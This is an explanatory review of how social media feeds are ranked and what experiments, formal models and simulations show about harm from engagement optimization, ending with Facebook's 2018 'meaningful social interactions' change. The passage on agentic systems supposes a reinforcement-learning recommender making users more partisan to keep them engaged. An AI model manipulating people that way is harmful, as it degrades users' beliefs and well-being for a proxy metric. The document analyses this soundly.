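# Feed-ranking experiments and changes of ranking objective as tests of harm from recommender systems

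## How feeds are ranked and what the experiments compare

A social media feed is the stream of posts that people see when they open Facebook, Instagram, X (Twitter until July 2023) or a similar service. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so the platform selects some and orders them. The simplest method is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. The large platforms mostly use engagement-based ranking. Engagement means the recorded actions users take on a post, such as liking, replying, sharing and spending time viewing it. The platform predicts how likely each user is to take these actions on each post, then puts the posts with the highest combined predictions at the top.

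Critics blame this kind of ranking for political division, misinformation and poor well-being. People click on things that anger them and stop to stare at things they would rather not have seen. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible gap between revealed preferences, which a platform infers from behaviour, and stated preferences, which people give when asked. A ranking system that learns only from behaviour could serve people badly by their own account.

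Since 2018, platforms and researchers have changed how feeds are ranked several times and recorded what followed. Facebook began ranking its feed by a points-based metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Researchers put some Facebook and Instagram users on chronological feeds around the 2020 US election, and later ran experiments on X. Others have reordered people's feeds to serve goals they chose themselves. Interpreting the results requires knowing how feed ranking works and what each change altered.

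### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

X is the easiest platform to describe because it publishes code. According to the documentation of its "For You" feed (X, 2026), when someone opens the app, the system gathers recent posts by accounts that person follows and posts by strangers that a similarity search finds across the platform. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) put the pool of candidates at about 1,700 posts per request in the version of the code that X released in 2025. Filters remove duplicates, posts older than 48 hours, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

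A model then predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this particular user is to take each of about 15 actions. The list runs from liking, replying and reposting to pressing "not interested" or reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ w_k · P(action k)

Here k runs over the list of actions, P(action k) is the predicted probability that this user will take action k on this post, and w_k is the weight, the number of points the platform gives for that action. Actions such as blocking the author carry negative weights. After a few adjustments, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top ones, with advertisements in between.

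A Russian trade-press article, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026), lists the weights X was using in August 2026. The weight is 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, −43.2 for "Not interested" and −234 for a report. Some readers of the code concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to correct them. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability of an action, not the number of times it occurs. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it would barely affect the ranking without a very large weight.

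Changing the weights can change the order of posts even when the model and the user stay the same. Suppose the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives post B 4% and 3%. At the August weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and B scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17, so B ranks first. If the reply weight is cut from 5 to 1, A ranks first, by 0.06 to 0.05. A change to the weights that leaves the rest of the ranking system alone is called a reweighting.

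The adjustments account for factors that are not in the sum. X progressively lowers the scores of an author's additional posts in the same feed, to no less than a quarter of their original value, and multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75. Some adjustments have had little to do with how the reader is likely to respond. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer applies those explicit boosts, although the checkmark is still an input to the model.

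*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes predicting what a user will do, which can be right or wrong, from deciding how much each action is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. On Instagram, much of that judgment is made in choosing a few "north-star" metrics. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Instagram's owner Meta, explains that an automated search tunes the weights on live traffic against these metrics, so nobody at Instagram need have decided how many likes a share is worth. The company's core metrics are how often people open the app and how many do so each day.

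The ranking objective is the quantity that a platform builds the system to maximize. The metric is the measured stand-in for what the platform wants, including the weight given to each kind of action.

### Changes since the systems under test

Most of the experiments tested systems that ran between 2020 and 2023. Twitter's ranker of early 2023, as Li and Gao describe it, started with roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from followed accounts. A simple statistical model narrowed these down, and a neural network then scored the rest using several thousand features of the user, the author and the post. X has since replaced that network with a transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. The transformer uses the sequence of a user's past actions, and X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature. PPC Land, a marketing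 news site, dates the first release of this system to 20 January 2026.

The weights also changed. In 2023 a reply was worth 13.5 points and a like 0.5, a ratio of 27 to 1. By August 2026 the ratio was 10 to 1. Ratios matter more than the weights themselves, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the order of posts unchanged. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the code from early December 2026, reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 to 55.72 points. But it also puts a like at 0.708 points, so the penalty has fallen since August from 86 likes to 79.

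The most recent account from a platform company is the October 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues, which describes Instagram's ranking. Instagram still adds up weighted predictions, though it also multiplies some groups of terms together. For some predicted actions, it has added a second term, with its own weight, for how far the prediction exceeds a baseline such as the viewer's usual rate. It did so because a predicted like partly reflects how readily the viewer likes posts in general. Predictions of likes have a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often the same person liked things in the past, so the plain sum gives likes extra influence on the score of every post shown to a habitual liker.

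The ranking formula is still a weighted sum of predicted actions, although the models and weights have changed. Findings from 2020–2023 should carry over to the extent that they depend on this form of ranking, but they are less informative about any effect that depended on one particular weight. A better predictor also lets the platform maximize the same sum more effectively, which matters a lot under one of the explanations below.

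### Three explanations of harm

The problem may be optimization itself. Likes are a proxy for enjoyment, and among a handful of ordinary posts, the one most likely to be liked is probably also the most enjoyable. But when a platform ranks thousands of posts whose authors have learned what gets likes, the top of the feed fills with posts that get them for other reasons. On this view, the choice of proxy hardly matters, because any proxy fails if a platform optimizes for it hard enough. Formal models of proxy failure try to specify when this happens. X seems to have had this problem with replies. According to Mick, X now labels posts that fish for replies, and X says that predicted replies to posts with this label earn no points. One switch is missing from the public code, so the rule may not yet be in effect.

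The metric explanation is narrower. It holds that platforms reward the wrong actions, or reward the right ones in the wrong proportions. Li and Gao separate one-click reactions (likes and reposts) from responses that take more effort (replies and quotations), and argue that simply adding them together lets many one-click reactions make up for a lack of the others. Their division is debatable, since a reply may just as easily be an insult. But if the metric is at fault, a platform could do less harm by choosing better weights or a better list of actions, without ranking any less aggressively.

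A feed may also be angry because of whom the user chose to follow and what those people chose to post, without any influence from an algorithm. Milli and colleagues point out that a correlation between emotional posts and high engagement could arise this way, and that a viewer may reach an extreme YouTube channel through an outside link or a subscription, without a recommendation.

Each explanation leads to different expectations:

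| Source of the harm | Ranking switched off | Weights changed | A different goal pursued as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization as such | Harm falls | Harm takes another form | The new goal goes wrong in turn |
| The metric | Harm falls | Harm follows the weights, up or down | Harm falls while ranking continues |
| Neither: users' choices and the supply of posts | Little changes | Little changes | Little changes, unless the new goal overrides what users chose |

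The explanations are compatible, and the answer may differ from one harm to another. For example, ranking could show people more hostile posts without changing what they think of the other party. A study of feed content could then find an effect while a study of attitudes finds none, and both could be correct.

The supply of posts also complicates the last row. Authors notice what the ranking rewards and write more of it, so over some years the metric may partly determine which posts are available to rank. An experiment on a small share of users for a few weeks will miss this effect.

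### Four comparisons

The research makes four kinds of comparison: ranked feeds against chronological ones, old ranking weights against new ones, the platform's ranking against an outsider's re-ranking, and a platform before and after a change. These differ in what they hold constant and in whether users were assigned at random.

Random assignment matters because people who choose a chronological feed differ from other users. They may already be warier of social media or more interested in news, and a simple comparison with everyone else would make those differences look like effects of the feed. Assigning feeds at random makes the two groups alike on average in every respect, including those nobody measured. Any later difference between them comes from the assignment or from chance, and differences due to chance shrink as the groups grow.

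Random assignment does not stop one user's treatment from affecting another user, which researchers call spillover. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists this among the researchers' own caveats about the 2020 experiments. People on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds the algorithm ranked. If ranking changes what those friends share, some of its influence reaches both groups, and comparing the groups misses that part. The researchers also warned that three months may be too short and that the results may not apply outside the United States.

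Researchers compare ranked and chronological feeds through experiments and audits. An experiment assigns people to use one feed or the other over time, and can measure effects on their beliefs and feelings. An audit collects both feeds for the same person at the same moment. Milli and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users, collecting the ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user first and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Because both lists come from the same person, differences between people do not affect the comparison. The audit can show which tweets the ranking selects and how people react to each one, but not how months of using such a feed would affect them.

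Testing old weights against new is the cleanest way to isolate the effect of the metric, and platforms do it constantly. Chen and colleagues describe six such tests on Instagram. Each test used every combination of two weights set to zero or to their working values, which gave four groups of users with 3% of traffic each. The rest of the ranker stayed the same. A related method is the holdback, in which a platform leaves a randomly chosen group on the old system after launching a new one. Instagram's six tests are less useful for studying harm because Instagram judged them on app sessions, viewing time, shares and similar quantities, and did not measure division, accuracy or well-being.

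Outside re-ranking still optimizes the feed, but for a different goal. Researchers take the posts that a platform has delivered, score them by another standard, and show users the new order, for instance through a browser extension. They don't need the platform's permission, which is a large practical advantage. However, they can only reorder the posts they receive, which the platform has already selected using its own metric.

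When a platform launches a change to everyone at once, as Facebook did with MSI, outsiders can only compare outcomes before and after it. That comparison also picks up the effects of elections, news and other product changes in the same period. X changes its ranking often. Its chief executive said in March 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, and by Mick's reading, the penalty for "not interested" took five different values between August and December 2026.

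### The chronological feed as a baseline

A chronological feed is also ranked, with recency as the only criterion, and it has its own biases. Much of this research nevertheless treats it as what people would see if nobody interfered.

A chronological feed gives more space to people who post often. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, of which 95 post once a day and 5 post twenty times a day. The five prolific accounts produce 100 of the day's 195 posts, just over half the feed. X's ranker demotes repeated posts by the same author, so switching it off gives more space to whoever posts most. This distorts measures of amplification, which express how much more often a post or group of posts appears under ranking than under the baseline. A friend who posts once a week can look "amplified" merely because her posts were hard to find in the chronological feed.

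A chronological feed also drops everything from accounts the user does not follow, which supplied about half the candidate posts in Twitter's 2023 system. If the feed is calmer or duller, the cause may be the loss of these posts rather than the change in order. The switch can also remove other parts of the ranking system, such as the 2023 boosts for paying authors. And people who find the new feed less interesting may open the app less, and so see less of everything, including harmful posts.

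A chronological feed removes both the optimization and the metric, which is the most serious limit on using these experiments to decide which of the two is to blame for harm. We would expect less harm under either explanation, so an improvement doesn't favor one over the other. A null result is more informative because it counts against both, at least for the outcome measured and within the scope of the experiment.

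Milli and colleagues also point out that if the ranking shows more emotional posts than the chronological feed does, from the same followed accounts, it could be exploiting a reflex, or it could equally be showing what the user would have picked by hand if they could choose single posts and not just whole accounts. To investigate this, they asked people which of the collected tweets they wanted to see and built a third timeline from the answers. It ranks posts as deliberately as Twitter's algorithm does, but by what users say they value.

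## What models and simulations predict about optimizing engagement

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy broke down as soon as central banks tried to use them for control. The optimization explanation of harm applies the law to likes. Several formal models address two questions the law leaves open, namely how strongly a platform has to optimize for a measure before it fails, and whether some measures hold up better than others.

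### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the law. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute, but each uses up a limited resource, so once that resource is fully used, one attribute can rise only if another falls. The machine raises its score on the objective step by step, as far as it can, and nobody revises the objective along the way.

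If the machine settles on a state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the machine could use to increase an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would then rise, so the machine would not have been in its best state.

The person may still come out ahead if the gains on the mentioned attributes are large enough. A second theorem specifies when they must lose. It assumes that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. The machine then drives the person's utility below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The assumption typically holds because of diminishing returns.

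Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a feed that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is their sum. The squares of the four may not add up to more than 100, which stands for users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. The objective includes revenue and engagement quality and omits the other two. Now let the first two start at 1 each and the last two at 7 each, and let the ranker raise the first pair together while the second pair falls:

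| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the objective from 2 to 10 helps everyone. Beyond 10, each increase does more harm than good. The last step has the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the objective while eliminating the remaining 2 points of diversity and well-being. Someone who tracked only the objective would see improvement at every step.

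The damage in the table is modest because no attribute can fall below zero. If the feed had started with no revenue or engagement quality, its total value would have been 14.1 both before and after full optimization. Unlimited harm requires an omitted attribute that can become very bad. Well-being might be such an attribute, but diversity has a lower limit, since a feed can hardly cover fewer than one topic.

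The theorem also does not show that optimization is harmful in itself, because an objective that included all four attributes would do no harm however strongly the machine optimized it. Blaming optimization itself requires the further premise that no platform can list and measure everything its users value. That is plausible, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give practical reasons for it, but their model assumes it and does not derive it.

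They also prove that revising the objective can help. The person should include the attributes with the highest "sensitivity", meaning the value gained per unit of resource used. If the machine does not waste resources, any sufficiently small improvement in that objective is then a real improvement for the person. In the first row of the table, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and about 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the platform's initial objective was the right one. By the third row all four sensitivities are equal, so the platform should change its objective.

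Platforms revise their metrics, so the assumption of a fixed objective fits them poorly. But revision only helps if the new objective includes what the old one left out. For example, Instagram's automated search for better weights optimizes for how often people open the app. Such a search could continue indefinitely without providing any information about community well-being.

### Impulsive and reflective users

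A platform could also fail to give its users what they want even when it is trying to. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it, when the guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, a user with an impulsive self and a reflective self scrolls through items one at a time. The impulsive self wants one more item with probability p, which they call the "moreishness" of the content, and when it does, the user scrolls on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gains an average value v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth W to it elsewhere.

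A session therefore has two stretches. The reflective self is interested for 1/(1−q) items on average, each with a net value of v − W. Then the user goes on scrolling from impulse alone for another p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two gives:

expected session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the expected value is negative, the user does not open the app at all.

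Increasing moreishness (p) lengthens the session but lowers its value to the user. If v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the average session is 2 items long and worth 4 to the user when p = 0. It is 3 items long and worth 3 at p = 0.5, 5 items long and worth 1 at p = 0.75, and 6 items long and worth nothing at p = 0.8. Any further increase makes the user quit, so engagement triples as p rises from 0 to 0.8 and then drops to zero.

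Longer sessions can also be good for users. If the platform holds p at 0 and finds content that raises q to 0.75, the session grows to 4 items and is worth 8. Raising p to two-thirds with the original content also gives a 4-item session, but one worth only 2. A platform that records only session length cannot distinguish these two cases, even with a randomized test of the two feeds.

The most moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each item's value, v, rises with its moreishness, p, according to v = 3 + 2p. The user is best off at p = 0.5, where they consume 3 items and get an overall value of 5. Engagement peaks at p ≈ 0.88, where they consume 9.5 items and get an overall value of zero. As in the four-attribute feed, increasing the proxy helps the user at first but later harms them.

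Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the most valuable, the engaging content either is more moreish or holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case requires no impulsive self. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also prove that maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing value if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

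This favors the metric explanation. The same degree of optimization can serve users or exploit them, depending on what lengthens their sessions. The model also suggests that a platform could keep ranking but ask people after their sessions how they felt, to check whether the longer ones were more worthwhile. Changing who runs the ranking would not be enough because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a well-meaning browser plugin that re-ranked posts by the user's past activity would make the same mistake as the platform.

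The model assumes that impulsive consumption exists and that the reflective self's preferences are the ones that count. It also assumes that users correctly judge what a visit is worth on average and stay away if the answer is negative. The platform can therefore leave users worse off than they could be, but not worse off than they would be without it. This excludes people who regret their scrolling every evening and return every morning, who are the people critics worry about most. The model contains a single user, so it makes no prediction about political division.

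### Rushed choices as training data

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, regard the gap between predicting clicks and identifying preferences as a general failing of algorithms that learn from human behavior. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested one consequence of this gap. Because people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in considered ones, an algorithm that learns from snap decisions should favor the user's own group more than one that learns from considered decisions.

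In their first experiment, 981 people each chose 4 films from a set of 42, shown three at a time. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose name the researchers assigned at random to signal race and gender. The researchers gave some participants 5 minutes, warned them that this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They gave others 15 minutes and told them this was plenty. Participants with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to pick a film if someone from their own group recommended it, and those with 5 minutes were 3.1 points more likely.

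The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first algorithm placed films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 slots higher than the others, and the second placed them about 1 slot higher.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the participants' choices gave no support to the idea that haste causes the bias. Unhurried participants preferred own-group recommendations by 0.8 points and rushed ones by 0.5, and neither figure differs reliably from zero. The algorithms trained on these choices still favored the user's own group, by 1.9 slots with the unhurried data and 3.3 with the rushed data. Agan and colleagues had predicted that an algorithm could show a bias too faint to detect in the choices themselves. A predictor averages away much of the randomness in individual choices, so group membership accounts for a larger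 share of the variation that remains. Sorting then turns small differences in predicted clicks into whole places in the ranking.

The Facebook evidence compares News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more over whom to befriend than over which posts to interact with, by 0.22 standard deviations on a combined index. If the theory is right, News Feed should be the more biased algorithm.

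The researchers asked American users to share their screens in video interviews. They recorded the first 60 News Feed posts of 662 people and the first 60 friend suggestions of 436 of them, and asked each person how much they wanted to see each post or add each suggested friend. News Feed tended to rank posts higher when people wanted to see them more. But among posts that people said they wanted to see equally, it ranked those by friends of the user's own race above those by other friends. Posts by same-race friends in the least-wanted quarter appeared nearly as high as posts by other friends in the next quarter up. The friend suggestions showed no detectable bias. In India, where the team compared Hindus and Muslims, News Feed again favored the user's own group and the friend suggestions again did not.

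Users might have overstated their interest in posts by friends of another race in order to look good. Agan and colleagues reply that this should also have produced an apparent bias in the friend suggestions, and it did not. Their reply is good, but the comparison has a larger weakness, which they acknowledge. The two algorithms rank different things and use inputs known only to Facebook, so they differ in many ways besides how deliberately people behave when using them. The audit is good evidence that News Feed's order departed from what users said they wanted, along lines of race and religion, but only suggestive evidence that automatic behavior was the reason.

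### Rankings that respond to their users

In *Ranking for engagement*, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2026) present a theory in which one user's clicks alter what the next user sees, an effect missing from the work above. In their model, giving more weight to likes and shares raises engagement but also misinformation and polarization, and personalized rankings increase polarization further. They propose an "engagement tax" on social interactions to change what a platform profits from rewarding.

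D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, simulated the theory and then tested it on people. A user sees a list of ten news articles about the same event, clicks on one and may then "highlight" (like or share) it. A click adds 1 point to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds a bonus that the researchers set anywhere from 0 to 100. The most popular articles appear at the top of the next user's list. A second setting controls personalization. At 0, everyone's clicks count equally for everyone. At 1, users on the left, in the center and on the right each get a ranking based only on their own group's behavior.

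To make the simulated users realistic, the team first observed 432 Americans choosing from lists of articles in random order. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so the top article of ten was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People clicked on articles matching their own stance more often than by chance. After clicking, about half of those with strong views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

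In the simulations, extreme and one-sided reading increased with both the highlight bonus and personalization. Personalization had the larger effect, especially on the gap between what left-leaning and right-leaning users read. People with strong views use highlights more, so a large bonus gives them more influence over the ranking. Personalization removes the opposing votes that would have balanced theirs. The articles they favor then rank higher, and more moderate people on the same side click on them.

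The human test, with 1,534 participants, compared a version of the list that used neither the bonus nor personalization with one that set both to their maximum. Under the second version, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news. Center participants showed no significant change. What people read was more extreme on all four topics, although the increase for climate change was not significant. The gap between what the two sides read widened on every topic except gender policy.

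The human test changed both settings at once, so only the simulation separates their effects. Each combination of topic and version had just three independent runs of the list. That is too few for a significance test on whole runs, so the reported significance comes from treating smaller blocks of clicks as separate observations. The "extreme" category also includes a good deal of ordinary partisan journalism, because it merges the "Left" and "Far Left" ratings from the website Ground News, and likewise "Right" and "Far Right". Participants said what they would like or share, and nobody measured whether their opinions changed.

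The neutral baseline was also a popularity ranking, but it rewarded only clicks. It put centrist news near the top, at an average position of 2.4 out of ten, while extreme-right articles averaged 7.7. Rewarding highlights and splitting the audience changed whose actions counted and by how much. That is closer to a change of metric, since the system optimized no harder than before. Within this small model, popularity ranking did not inherently favor the extremes. The effect of rewarding highlights depends on a pattern the researchers measured and built in, that people with strong views highlight more, and on a highlight counting 101 times as much as a plain click. The researchers expect weaker effects where engagement is less concentrated among people with strong views.

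### Division with little ranking

Other simulations suggest that division would arise even if platforms did very little ranking. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulated a platform with 500 users played by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. Each user had a persona, including party, ideology, religion and interests, drawn from a survey of American voters. Over 10,000 steps, the users wrote posts about news stories, reposted one another and chose whom to follow.

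The simulated users sorted themselves by party. On an index that runs from −1, when all follows stay within a group, to 1, when all cross between groups, the average over five runs was −0.84, which means that about 92% of follows stayed within the group. Attention was very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of reposts. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in follower numbers, and it was practically absent in one of the five runs.

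Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms or engagement optimization". Their basic platform does not quite support that, because it has a simple recommendation algorithm. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the user did not follow, and the system favored posts with many reposts when choosing that half.

A better test is the version that showed strangers' posts newest first. Unlike a usual chronological feed, it still included posts from unfollowed accounts, but it no longer favored popular posts. The most-followed account had 56 followers on average, down from 203, so attention became much more equal. Partisan sorting did not decrease, and the link between extremity and influence grew stronger. Larooij and Törnberg suspect that extreme posts stand out more in a feed that isn't filtered by popularity. The most promising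 of the five other changes they tried favored posts that showed empathy and reasoning. It moved the index from −0.84 to −0.74 but concentrated attention on a few high-scoring posts.

This null result is evidence against both optimization and the metric as causes of sorting. The strength of that evidence depends on whether language models choose whom to follow as people do. A model assigned a partisan persona may follow its own side because it has learned from online text that Republicans and Democrats are supposed to behave that way. In that case, the researchers' prompts created the division. Two other language models gave similar results, but they learned from much the same kind of text. Hiding users' biographies when the models chose whom to follow made little difference, which at least rules out simple matching of profile descriptions.

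Researchers have compared some results of such simulations with human behavior. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) tested three ways of getting people to engage with verified news in a simulation with 13,835 artificial users of Twitter/X. The researchers compared the results for one of these, adding news posts to the feed, with those of a similar study of human participants. The direction of the effect and its size per added dose agreed well. Moving news higher up the feed had the largest effect in the simulation, but the comparison with people did not cover it. The comparison also concerned engagement with news over 20 time steps, so the agreement gives little reason to trust a simulation of which communities form over 10,000 steps.

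### Whether harm grows with agency

In the models described so far, a ranker maximizes a number. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) argue that it also matters how much the system acts as an agent. They describe four characteristics that make a system more agentic: it can reach a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a human approving each action, it behaves as if it had a measurable objective, and it plans over long periods. The more of these a system has, they argue, the more we should expect harms that are delayed, spread across society and hard to trace.

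Most of the engagement-based ranking described so far predicts what a user will do with a post now. A system trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its actions, can instead optimize for engagement over weeks or months. One way to increase that engagement is to change the user. If people with strong party loyalties are easier to keep engaged, such a system would have an incentive to make its users more partisan. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work on this incentive and note that Meta, YouTube and Spotify have deployed recommenders that use reinforcement learning.

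The social media example gives limited support to the claim that more agency brings more harm, partly because, as Chan and colleagues concede, many of the harms people attribute to social media do not involve algorithms trained to act over long periods. A ranker that adds up predicted likes and replies acts without human approval and pursues a measurable objective, but it does little or no planning. If such a ranker causes division, it shows that harm does not require much agency. Chan and colleagues also note that the evidence is mixed on whether social media causes many of these harms at all.

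To support the claim, researchers would have to vary how far ahead a ranker plans while keeping the metric fixed. They could randomly assign users to two rankers that choose from the same posts and give the same weights to the same actions. One would maximize the score of the next session, and the other the total over several months. Users of the second would have to change more in their tastes or beliefs, and in the direction that made them easier to engage. Without such a comparison, any additional harm from the newer system could come from better predictions or a different metric. An incentive to change users is a reason to look for the effect but doesn't establish it, since a ranker may never learn how to produce it.

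In the model of impulsive and reflective users, a ranker that plans ahead can still produce a feed that does users no good. A ranker that optimized only for the current session might make the feed so hard to stop using that the user quits. One that planned ahead would stop just short of that, where sessions are as long as the user will tolerate and worth nothing to them. Planning ahead could still plausibly make a feed better in practice, because a platform that wants to keep its users has a reason not to drive them away.

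## Facebook's 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook revised its ranking objective, which is the remedy implied by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The managers of its main feed, the News Feed, changed their goal from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family, and they adopted "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) as their metric. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed internal documents in which Facebook employees warned that the new ranking favored outrage. Most of what outsiders know about the change comes from journalists who read those documents.

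### Well-being and falling engagement

Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). He wrote that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher in the feed. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that gets people talking. Because space in the feed is limited, people would see fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Pages, the public profiles of organizations, would lose the most reach if people rarely reacted to or commented on their posts.

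Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, justified the change as good for users' well-being. Facebook had reviewed the research a month earlier in *Hard Questions* (2017), and Zuckerberg cited findings that passively watching and reading is less good for people than interacting with others. He also described the change as a sacrifice, since he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), total time had already fallen by about 5% in the last quarter of 2017, after Facebook changed its video recommendations, while the number of daily users rose from 1.37 to 1.4 billion. Nieman Lab quoted Zuckerberg as saying the drop was 50 million hours a day, which is about two minutes per daily user.

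Inside the company, employees gave another reason for the change, which was the fear that users would eventually leave Facebook altogether. In a Wall Street Journal investigation, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found that comments, likes and reshares (posts that users pass on to their own friends) had declined through 2017. People had also been posting less of their own material for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. One data scientist later wrote that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they came to suspect the growing share of video and other professional content.

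The two motives are compatible. In a training video, an employee said the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the two motives call for different metrics. A metric for well-being has to account for how a comment affects the people involved, while a metric for stopping the decline in comments can count any comment, whatever its effect.

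### How the points worked

Facebook had little more than a month to choose the weights. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the leaked documents (Metz, 2021), the team surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The team also ran experiments that gave some posts slightly more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback, so the weights also partly reflected what kept users posting.

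In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction (such as "love" or "angry") and a reshare with no added text were each worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Comments, messages and reshares counted as significant if they had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), and messages and reshares also counted if they had a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

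Press accounts agree on these values but not on the points for event responses. Metz reports 15 points for an RSVP, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 and list a reply to an invitation separately at 5. Accounts also differ on when reactions became worth five likes. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) dates the change to 2017, while Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* (2021) dates it to the launch of reactions, about five years before the leak. Both dates precede MSI, so the five-to-one ratio alone cannot explain why the feed changed in 2018.

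Suppose post A is a friend's wedding photo, with 300 likes and 4 significant comments. Post B is about a political row, and it has 60 likes, 40 angry reactions and 8 significant comments. Leaving out the multipliers for closeness, the scores are:

A = 300 × 1 + 4 × 30 = 420

B = 60 × 1 + 40 × 5 + 8 × 30 = 500

| Ranked by | Post A | Post B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes alone | 300 | 60 | A |
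| MSI | 420 | 500 | B |
| MSI with angry reactions worth nothing | 420 | 300 | A |

Post A has nearly three times as many interactions, but post B has more of the kinds that earn the most points. The example treats these counts as known in advance, but Facebook had to predict them for each user, as in the weighted sum described earlier.

Setting the anger weight to zero, as Facebook did in 2020, returns A to first place. But five more significant comments would put B ahead again, with 450 points, because hostile comments count as much as friendly ones. "You are a complete idiot" qualifies for 30 points because it has five different words, while "Congratulations!" doesn't qualify.

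The multipliers for closeness have the opposite effect. If all of B's interactions were between strangers, its score would drop from 500 to 150. Facebook was therefore discouraging quarrels between strangers much more than quarrels between friends.

Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a nonprofit research group, pointed out to CNN that the internal note on the weights did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. In terms of the model of omitted attributes, Facebook added conversation between friends to its objective but omitted the tone of that conversation. It also gave 30 points to a reshare with a few words attached, although many of the users it surveyed placed little value on having their posts reshared. They saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

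A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was no "sea change", since the company had counted likes, comments and shares before. That is a fair description of which actions counted, but Facebook also changed the weights on those actions, the discounts for social distance between users and the amount of public content in the feed, all at the same time.

### The evidence inside Facebook
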